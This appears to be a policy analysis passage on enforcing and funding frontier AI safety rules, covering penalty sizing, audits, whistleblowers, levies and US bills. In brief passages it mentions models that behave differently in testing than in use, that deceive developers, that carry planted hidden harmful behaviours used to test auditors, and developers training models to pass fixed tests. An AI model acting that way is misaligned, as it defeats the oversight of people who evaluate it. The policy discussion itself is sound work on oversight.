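
Few people understand both frontier models and auditing, and many of them own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members hold them if they disclose it. Recent employees of AI companies could do narrow technical jobs under supervision. Universities could supply more people, since many researchers have the technical skills and could learn auditing.

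The small number of developers also makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. Auditors in other fields often see a threat to their independence when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. If an auditor worked only for the six companies in the White House accord and charged each the same, each would provide about 17% of its fees. The auditor would need other kinds of client, or the limit would have to be higher for AI.

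There is also no agreement on what an AI auditor should test or what counts as a pass. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, has published a first standard, but it mainly concerns the auditor's independence, access and freedom to publish. Auditors can already check whether a company followed its own procedures, but until they agree on how to measure how dangerous a model is, two competent auditors could examine the same model and disagree about whether it is safe enough.

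### How large must a penalty be?

The firm in the worked example has $5 billion in assets and ought to spend $300 million on safety. By spending nothing, it cuts its own expected costs by about $205 million. If q is the chance that someone catches the firm and F is the penalty, breaking the rule stops being profitable when

q × F > $205 million

If the chance is one in four, the penalty must therefore exceed $820 million.

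California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would add only $250,000 to the firm's expected costs. To deter the firm, the state would have to be able to prove more than 820 separate violations. Illinois and New York can charge $3 million for each violation after the first, so they would have to be able to prove about 275.

For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion. With a one-in-four chance of being fined, the expected fine is $375 million, well above the $205 million saving. But the European Commission may impose a smaller fine. At half the maximum, the expected fine would be about $188 million, and the company would still gain slightly by not complying. A company with a turnover of $20 billion would also gain, even if it expected the maximum, because its expected fine would be $150 million.

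Better detection reduces the penalty needed:

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter the firm |
|---|---|
| 10% | $2.05 billion |
| 25% | $820 million |
| 50% | $410 million |
| 75% | $273 million |

If the chance of detecting a violation were below about 4%, no fine would deter the firm, because the fine needed would be more than the firm owns. A regulator can therefore make up for weak inspection powers by threatening larger fines only up to a point.

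A court order to obey the rule would also help. If the firm had to start spending the $300 million as soon as it was caught, it would lose its saving and pay the fine, so a penalty of $615 million would be enough to deter it. This assumes the order comes early. A company that delays the order through two years of litigation may have replaced the model several times by then.

Enforcement also depends on who can sue. In Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The June draft in Congress would have let both federal and state attorneys general enforce the rules, so that a company could not avoid enforcement by persuading one office not to act.

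### Sanctions other than fines

Taking a product off the market can cost a company more than any of these fines. A company with a turnover of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so a six-day suspension would cost it roughly $820 million in revenue, though the company would save some running costs. A regulator that must approve a model can also withdraw approval without waiting for proof of harm.

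This threat is weakened by the harm it would do to customers. If hospitals and banks relied on a model, officials might hesitate to switch it off, and the company would know that. A narrower order would be more believable, such as suspending only the newest model or forbidding further releases until the company had fixed the problem. American states have nothing comparable. Illinois bars large developers from operating without a current disclosure statement, but the penalty for not filing one is $1,000 a day, so a company could ignore the rule for a year by paying $365,000 plus the fees it owed.

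Personal liability gives executives a reason to prevent damage even if the company could not pay for it. American chief executives who knowingly certify false financial reports can go to prison. Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act, prosecutors can charge a director whose neglect contributed to the company's offence. An AI law could similarly require a named executive to certify that the company has followed its safety framework. It should also require that person to make reasonable enquiries first, because otherwise executives would be safest knowing as little as possible. Illinois requires the lead auditor's signature but not the chief executive's.

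An insurer can act faster than a court, since it can raise premiums or refuse to renew a policy without proving that the company broke the law. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators by how well they manage risk, rather than by whether they meet the legal minimum. But losing insurance hurts only a company that needs it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require developers that want public contracts to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Without such a requirement, the firm in the worked example would go uninsured.

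Whistleblower protection raises the chance of detection. It matters most for deliberate concealment, which audits at levels 1 and 2 are unlikely to find. Illinois's law closely follows California's and protects the same limited group of staff, so an engineer outside this group who found a falsified test would have to rely on older, more general laws. When a protected employee anonymously reports a danger inside a large company, the company must give monthly updates on its response.

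Whistleblowers also need a remedy if the company punishes them anyway. California lets protected employees sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees, according to WSGR Data Advisor. In Connecticut, a similar ban on retaliation against AI workers took effect in October 2026.

A reward would give employees a stronger reason to speak up. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. California's maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million, so a 30% share would be $300,000, which is less than many AI engineers earn in a year. The minimum 10% share of a $1.5 billion fine, by contrast, would be $150 million.

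### Could audits become a paper exercise?

Critics of compulsory audits fear that companies will learn to produce the right documents without becoming safer, as has happened elsewhere. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japanese nuclear regulation before the Fukushima disaster, which found that operators and officials followed the formal procedures while avoiding "uncomfortable knowledge". In Gujarat, the regulator trusted the audits so little that it barely reviewed them.

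AI audits are especially vulnerable to this danger because the standards are new. Developers may train their models to pass the tests if auditors always run the same ones, or look for a lenient auditor if auditors can choose their own methods. Brundage and colleagues suggest setting stable goals for audits while letting the methods change, and keeping some tests secret from developers.

The Gujarat experiment suggests several signs that audits have become a formality. One is a low price. An auditor who charges much less than the work would cost is probably not doing all of it, so a level 2 audit for $100,000 ought to worry a regulator. Another is a cluster of results just below a limit. If developers kept finding that their models were just below the danger level that would trigger expensive safeguards, officials should ask for the raw results.

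The most direct way to check an audit is to have a second team repeat part of it with the same access, and to publish how often the two teams disagree. A regulator could also test auditors by asking a developer to plant a known fault, such as a missing log or a model with a hidden harmful behavior, without the auditors' knowledge. If the auditors missed most of the planted faults, their clean reports on real systems would be very little evidence of compliance.

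## How can safety research be paid for alongside compliance?

Auditors can use only the methods researchers have developed, and for the most serious dangers those methods are still poor. Nobody can yet show reliably that a capable model behaves the same way in use as it does in a test. A law can require developers to solve problems like this, but they may be unable to comply until someone funds the research.

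### Why a mandate may not produce the research

Firms facing a rule usually look for the cheapest way to comply, and their research has the same aim. The economist David Popp studied this at American power plants in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2003). Before 1990, new coal plants had to fit scrubbers, which take sulphur dioxide out of the smoke, and many had to remove 90% of it. Inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but barely increased the amount they removed, because a plant gained nothing by removing 95%. The 1990 law let plants sell pollution permits they didn't need, and later inventions removed more.

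A developer that must test its models for dangerous capabilities has a similar reason to pay for quicker tests, but less reason to pay for better ones, because they might reveal a danger and require it to add expensive safeguards.

Rivals can also use safety research without paying for it. Suppose a method for detecting deception in AI models would cost $30 million to develop and would save each of six developers $10 million. The industry would gain $60 million, twice the cost. But a developer that paid for the work alone would lose $20 million, so each would rather wait for another to do it. A mandate changes this only if it requires something that companies can't deliver without the research.

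### Can a demanding standard force companies to invent?

Legislators sometimes pass technology-forcing standards, which require a result that no company can yet achieve and set a deadline for it. They hope the threat of penalties will lead companies to make the necessary inventions.

The best-known example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970. It required cars from the 1975 model year to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel than 1970 models, with a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. The government could fine a company up to $10,000 for each non-compliant car it sold, more than most cars cost. Carmakers said they could not meet the standards in time, and Lee Iacocca of Ford warned that the law might stop production altogether.

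Much of the solution came from the carmakers' suppliers. A catalytic converter passes exhaust gas over metals such as platinum, which turn most of the pollutants into less harmful gases. Corning, a glass company, developed a ceramic honeycomb to hold the metals, and the chemicals company Engelhard worked on the coating. Both could sell to every carmaker, so their research was profitable even though the whole industry benefited. Most new American cars had converters by the 1975 model year.

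However, the deadlines slipped. In 1973 a federal appeals court told the Environmental Protection Agency to reconsider its refusal to give carmakers more time, partly because of the economic damage if a large manufacturer had to stop selling cars. The agency granted an extra year, and further delays followed. The original limit on unburnt fuel took effect in 1980, and the limit on nitrogen oxides only in the mid-1990s. Cars still became far cleaner than the industry had said was practical.

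California was less successful in 1990, when it required zero-emission cars to make up 2% of large carmakers' sales in the state in 1998. Batteries did not improve fast enough, and the state dropped its early targets in 1996.

The 1970 law had the advantage that anyone with the right equipment could measure grams of pollution per mile, and that chemists already knew catalysts could clean exhaust gas. Protecting model weights against theft is a similar problem, since engineers know many of the necessary techniques and skilled hackers can test the result. A technology-forcing standard for weight security might therefore work, and would create a market for specialist suppliers. A standard for deception would be much harder to write, because if a law demanded a 90% cut in how often models deceive their developers, the easiest way to comply would be to use a test that misses most deception.

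The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have put some pressure on auditors to improve their methods. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, an auditor applying for a licence must explain how its methods will keep up with changes in AI, and can lose the licence if those methods become obsolete. Auditors would have to recover the cost of better methods from their clients, who might prefer a cheaper audit.

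### General taxation

Governments can pay for research that no company wants to fund, including research that might embarrass companies. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models and studies how to make them safer, had an annual budget of about £66 million as of 2025. It also runs the Alignment Project, which gives grants to outside researchers working on how to make AI systems behave as people intend.

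The United States spends much less on CAISI, its closest equivalent. Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office put the figure at $15 million, which would still be about a sixth of the British budget.

| Funder | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million | Yearly, as of 2025 |
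| Alignment Project, run by the UK institute | £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI | Total by February 2026 |
| CAISI | $10 million to $15 million | Fiscal 2026 |
| Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving | About $40 million | One call for technical safety proposals in 2025 |
| AI Safety Fund, created by AI developers and charitable donors | Just over $10 million | Total announced in 2023 |

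These sums cover different periods and include testing as well as research, so adding them would not give a yearly total. They also omit the largest part, the spending of frontier developers, which do much of the research themselves and seldom publish what it costs. As another rough measure, the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated that about 2% of AI research papers published between 2017 and 2022 concerned safety. That count leaves out unpublished work inside companies, and the field has grown since.

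Public funding is vulnerable to politics. CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and was renamed as the government's priorities changed. A research group that needs five years to answer a question can't plan well if its budget might disappear after an election. General taxation also makes the public pay to reduce a danger that companies create, so the price of AI products doesn't include that cost.

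### User fees

A user fee makes regulated companies pay for the regulator's work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to recover nearly all of its budget of more than $900 million a year from these fees. Operators pay more than $5 million a year for each power reactor, and companies also pay for the time staff spend reviewing their applications, at $318 an hour in fiscal 2025. Congress has since given developers of advanced reactors an hourly rate of less than half that. It also lets the NRC use tax money to prepare rules for new kinds of reactor, so owners of existing plants don't have to pay for that work.

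The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies fees since 1992 and device makers since 2002. In the year to September 2026, a company paid about $4.7 million to submit a new drug with clinical data. Device makers paid about $579,000 for a full approval and $26,000 for a 510(k) review, with discounts for small firms. Fees now cover about two-thirds of the cost of the FDA's work on drugs.

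The new office that will administer New York's RAISE Act can charge large AI developers for its costs. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have let CAISI charge large frontier developers and the organisations that audit them, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

Fees grow with the regulator's workload and are easy to justify to taxpayers. They are less suitable for long-term research because companies expect something in return, usually a quick decision. The FDA's drug fees helped it approve drugs faster, but until 2002 it could not spend them on monitoring drugs for harm after approval.

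### Do fees bend the regulator?

Drug companies pay the fee whether or not the FDA approves their product, so it is not a direct payment for approval. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA and the industry negotiate the agency's performance targets, most of which are deadlines.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter et al., 2008) found that the FDA approved an unusual number of drugs in the last two months before a review deadline. The odds that a company would later withdraw one of these drugs for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high as for drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, were 4.4 times as high. Because withdrawals are rare, the true ratio for them could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.3 to about 28.

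FDA officials said the data contained errors. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues published a study that again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. They also found signs that deadlines had cut short the discussions in which reviewers weigh late doubts about a drug.

Faster reviews also help patients. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs under the fee system had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000. So the fee system may well have been worth having even if its deadlines caused some bad approvals.

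Relying on company fees could be riskier for an AI regulator than for a drug regulator, because a single bad approval might do far more damage than one bad drug. The evidence suggests that review deadlines are the main risk. A legislature could therefore set the fees in permanent law and keep companies out of negotiations over review targets. It could also let officials pause a deadline when a test gives a worrying result.

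### Joint industry institutes

Companies can pool their money for research that benefits all of them. In the example of the $30 million deception detector, each of the six developers could contribute $5 million and save $10 million. But if one dropped out, the other five would still gain by paying $6 million each, and the sixth would get the method free.

An industry can pay for research through voluntary contributions, as American electricity companies do. After a blackout across the north-eastern United States in 1965, senators proposed a tax on electricity to pay for a federal research programme. The companies responded by founding the Electric Power Research Institute in 1972. Their contributions help fund the institute, which now has more than $400 million a year to spend on subjects from power lines to the ageing of nuclear plants.

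Joint funding of the electricity research institute worked best when utilities had local monopolies and could pass the cost on to customers. As American states prepared to open their electricity markets to competition, utilities cut their research spending by about a third between 1993 and 1996. The institute began to let members pay only for the projects they wanted. AI developers already compete with each other, so a joint AI institute would face the same competition among its members from the start.

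AI developers' first joint attempt to fund safety research is small. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which created the AI Safety Fund that year to support independent researchers. Some of the fund's initial $10 million came from charitable donors.

Joint research can also become an agreement to do very little. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution control to avoid competing to develop cleaner cars. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, a year before Congress set its targets of a 90% cut in emissions. An AI research institute should therefore publish its results and include members from outside the industry, and companies should remain free to exceed its recommendations.

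The threat of a tax helped to create the electricity institute. A legislature could apply similar pressure by passing a compulsory levy and exempting companies that pay an equal amount to an approved joint institute, so that a company would save no money by dropping out.

### An earmarked levy

Britain introduced a compulsory gambling levy in April 2025. Gambling companies pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings, and most online operators pay the highest rate. The government expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year. Half pays for treatment, 30% for preventing harm, and 20% for research. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, distributes the research money, so gambling companies do not choose the projects.

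The levy replaced voluntary donations. Some companies had given only token sums, and some academics had refused the money because they did not want to depend on the industry they were studying.

An AI levy could raise a useful amount at a very low rate. If AI developers earned $100 billion a year between them, a levy of 0.1% would raise

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million a year

A levy of 0.1% of developers' revenue that raised $100 million a year would match the annual funding that the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised for CAISI. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would pay $20 million. If it passed on the whole cost, a $20 monthly subscription would rise by two cents. Assuming each researcher costs $500,000 a year, including computing, the levy would fund 200 researchers.

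But if lawmakers divided the money as Britain does, research would get only $20 million, enough for 40 people. Giving CAISI its $100 million and researchers another $100 million would require a rate of 0.2%.

Deciding what to tax is harder. A company that sells only AI models can easily report its AI revenue, but a search engine or social network that earns its money from advertising may use AI throughout its business, which makes its AI revenue hard to separate. A tax on revenue also misses developers with nothing to sell yet, such as Safe Superintelligence.

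Lawmakers could charge the levy on development spending instead. The July FRONTIER Act already defines this spending to decide which companies are large enough to regulate. But its definition includes money spent on security and evaluation, so companies would pay a higher levy if they spent more on either. Exempting such spending would solve that problem but give companies a reason to describe other work as security or evaluation. A levy on what companies spend on computing for training would be simpler, although it would favour those that found ways to train dangerous models cheaply.

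Any of these levies would rise and fall with the industry. If revenue halved, researchers would lose half their funding, perhaps while struggling companies were also cutting their safety teams. The research funder could save part of the money in good years to avoid sudden cuts.

### A required share of research budgets

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and 24 co-authors made the much larger request that major technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The idea had been circulating since the previous autumn, and a group of Western and Chinese scientists had asked for a similar commitment.

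As of December 2026, no AI safety law required companies to spend a third of their AI development budgets on safety research. The size of that sum may be one reason. The July FRONTIER Act places its strictest duties on companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. A third of that is about $1.1 billion a year, so a single company at the threshold would have to spend 11 times what the 0.1% levy in the example would raise from the whole industry.

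Some governments require companies to spend a fixed share of revenue on research. Brazil obliges oil companies to put 1% of the gross revenue from their most productive fields into research and development, and a large part must go to approved universities and institutes. In recent years this has come to roughly four billion reais a year. Officials can verify the amount owed fairly easily because they already measure the oil for tax purposes.

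OpenAI's voluntary promise shows what can go wrong when nobody can verify the share of resources given to safety research. In July 2023 the company said it would give a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received close to that amount.

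A one-third rule would also be crude, because the right share might be well over a third for a company close to building systems that can design their successors, and much lower for one that adapts other companies' models. A smaller compulsory share, partly reserved for independent researchers, as in Brazil, would be easier to defend and check.

### Tax credits, fines and prizes

A tax credit reduces a company's tax bill when it spends money on an approved purpose. The United States has a general research credit and another for drugs that treat rare diseases. The second is worth 25% of the cost of clinical trials, down from 50% before Congress cut it in 2017.

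A tax credit for AI safety research would leave research decisions to companies, which know their own models best, but it would do little for research that mainly benefits others. A 25% credit would cut the cost of the $30 million deception detector to $22.5 million, still far more than the $10 million any one developer would gain from it. The credit would have to exceed two-thirds before a company would do the work alone. An ordinary tax credit also gives little immediate help to a loss-making developer, because it has no profits to be taxed.

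Fines can pay for research too. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, criminal settlements with BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, provided $500 million for a 30-year programme at the US National Academies on the Gulf's environment and the safety of offshore drilling. But the money comes only after something has gone badly wrong, and matching one year of the levy in the example would take 100 maximum penalties under California's SB 53. An agency that keeps its own fines might also look for easy cases, so the money should go to a separate research funder.

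With a prize, the funder pays only for approaches that succeed. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in software, and gave the winning team $4 million in August 2025. The organisers planted 70 flaws for the final, and the teams' systems found 54 of them and repaired 43. The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not known about. The finalists agreed to publish their systems for others to use.

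The contest worked because the judges knew where the planted flaws were. Organisers of an AI safety prize could train a model to behave badly in particular circumstances and reward the first team to discover the hidden behaviour, whereas a prize for "making AI safe" would have no clear test for winning. A method that finds planted faults might still miss faults that arise naturally. Contestants have to pay for their work before they know whether they will win, so universities would usually need grants as well.

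### Would the money pay for anything new?

When the law rewards companies for a type of spending, they tend to overstate it. China cuts the profits tax from 25% to 15% for companies that spend more than a fixed share of sales on research and meet some other conditions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* that many companies reported spending just above the required share. About a quarter of the reported increase came from relabelling administrative costs as research.

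Ordinary AI work would be even easier to relabel as safety research. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something dangerous, but also makes it a better product. Security engineers protect both model weights from thieves and trade secrets from competitors. A company told to spend a third of its research budget on safety could probably meet much of the target by reclassifying existing staff.

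One way to limit this is to count only work that the company shares with its rivals. A developer would be reluctant to publish the details of a product improvement just to fill a quota. Some safety findings, such as a reliable way to remove a model's safeguards, are too dangerous to publish, so companies could report those confidentially to a regulator and other developers. The rule would exclude some useful private work, but developers already have more reason to pay for that than for shared work.

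New funding can also displace existing funding. Suppose a developer gives outside researchers $15 million a year and then has to pay a $20 million levy to fund them. If it cancels its grants, researchers gain only $5 million. Governments do something similar. In a 2007 study of American state lotteries whose profits were reserved for schools, the economists William Evans and Ping Zhang found that school spending rose by less than the lotteries brought in, evidently because legislators used some of the money to replace what they would have spent anyway.

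A law could make the levy less likely to replace existing funding by letting companies deduct grants to independent researchers only if the grants exceed the company's past giving. It could also let the government use the levy money only if it maintains its own research budget. Neither rule would work perfectly, because nobody can observe what a company or legislature would have done without the levy. But a levy would still be worthwhile if half the money were new.

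### Who should choose the projects?

Developers know which safety problems are urgent, but may avoid questions with inconvenient answers. Officials can ask those questions, but may prefer subjects that suit the current administration. Academic committees are more independent of both, but can be slow and may favour work that leads to respectable papers over dull work such as building better security tools.

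Government and industry could fund safety research jointly without controlling it, as they do at the Health Effects Institute in Boston. The Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry set up the institute in 1980 to study the health effects of vehicle emissions, after years of arguing over each other's evidence. Each provides about half of its core funding. An independent board oversees the institute, scientists choose and review the studies, and the results are published whether or not the funders like them.

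The institute's most important test came after two large American studies linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. Industry groups disputed the findings and wanted access to the data. The institute appointed a new team to reanalyse the data, and in 2000 the team largely confirmed the original results. A reanalysis paid for only by the government or only by carmakers would have been easier for the other side to dismiss.

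An AI version would need access to frontier models as well as money. Academics can study open-weight models freely, but may not be able to examine the internal models that pose the greatest risks. Developers could pay part of a levy in computing time and supervised access, if the institute decided which researchers received it. Otherwise a company could appear generous while denying its critics access.

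### What American legislation would pay for

The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 had the most detailed research provisions. It would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and created prizes for AI research in eight areas, including interpretability (the study of how models work internally), chip design and border security. The Energy Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would have built shared facilities for testing AI systems. The draft would also have given grants to maintainers of important open-source software to fix security flaws, and required large frontier developers to give them access to AI models for this work.

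Most of CAISI's money would probably have gone to checking models rather than finding ways to make them safer. The Cato Institute describes CAISI's main job under the draft as research and testing to support policymaking, including independent evaluations of what models can do and whether developers' safety claims are true. Developing better tests is an important kind of safety research, but it doesn't fix the models that fail them.

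An authorisation allows Congress to spend up to a certain amount, but a separate appropriations law has to provide the money each year. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised more than $15 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal 2024, but Congress appropriated about $9 billion.

On 25 June the House science committee unanimously approved a separate bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would make CAISI permanent and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call reports that Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the limit on how many technical experts it could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a larger budget.

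The committee also voted 29–0 to put the National AI Research Resource into law. This programme began as a pilot in 2024 and gives researchers and students access to computing power and data. Obernolte wants to prevent advanced research from happening only "behind closed doors" at large companies, and says the resource would help people develop safe and trustworthy AI. The Institute for Law & AI considers the equivalent section of the June draft mostly irrelevant to catastrophic risk. The programme's effect on safety depends largely on who gets the computing time, since supporting every kind of AI research may improve models' capabilities as much as their safety.

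California's SB 53 sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research on safe and ethical AI, but that part of the law has no effect until the legislature provides the money.

The three proposals before Congress in December focus on oversight. Hashim and colleagues describe them without mentioning a research fund. When Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act, it listed safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties but no money for research. Representative Don Beyer said at the time that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so they could still add research funding.

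SAFE would need a larger budget for oversight alone, because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Placing 20 CAISI evaluators in each of six companies, at $400,000 a person, would cost $48 million a year. That is more than twice what the House science committee's bill would authorise for the whole centre, and it doesn't include any research into better tests.
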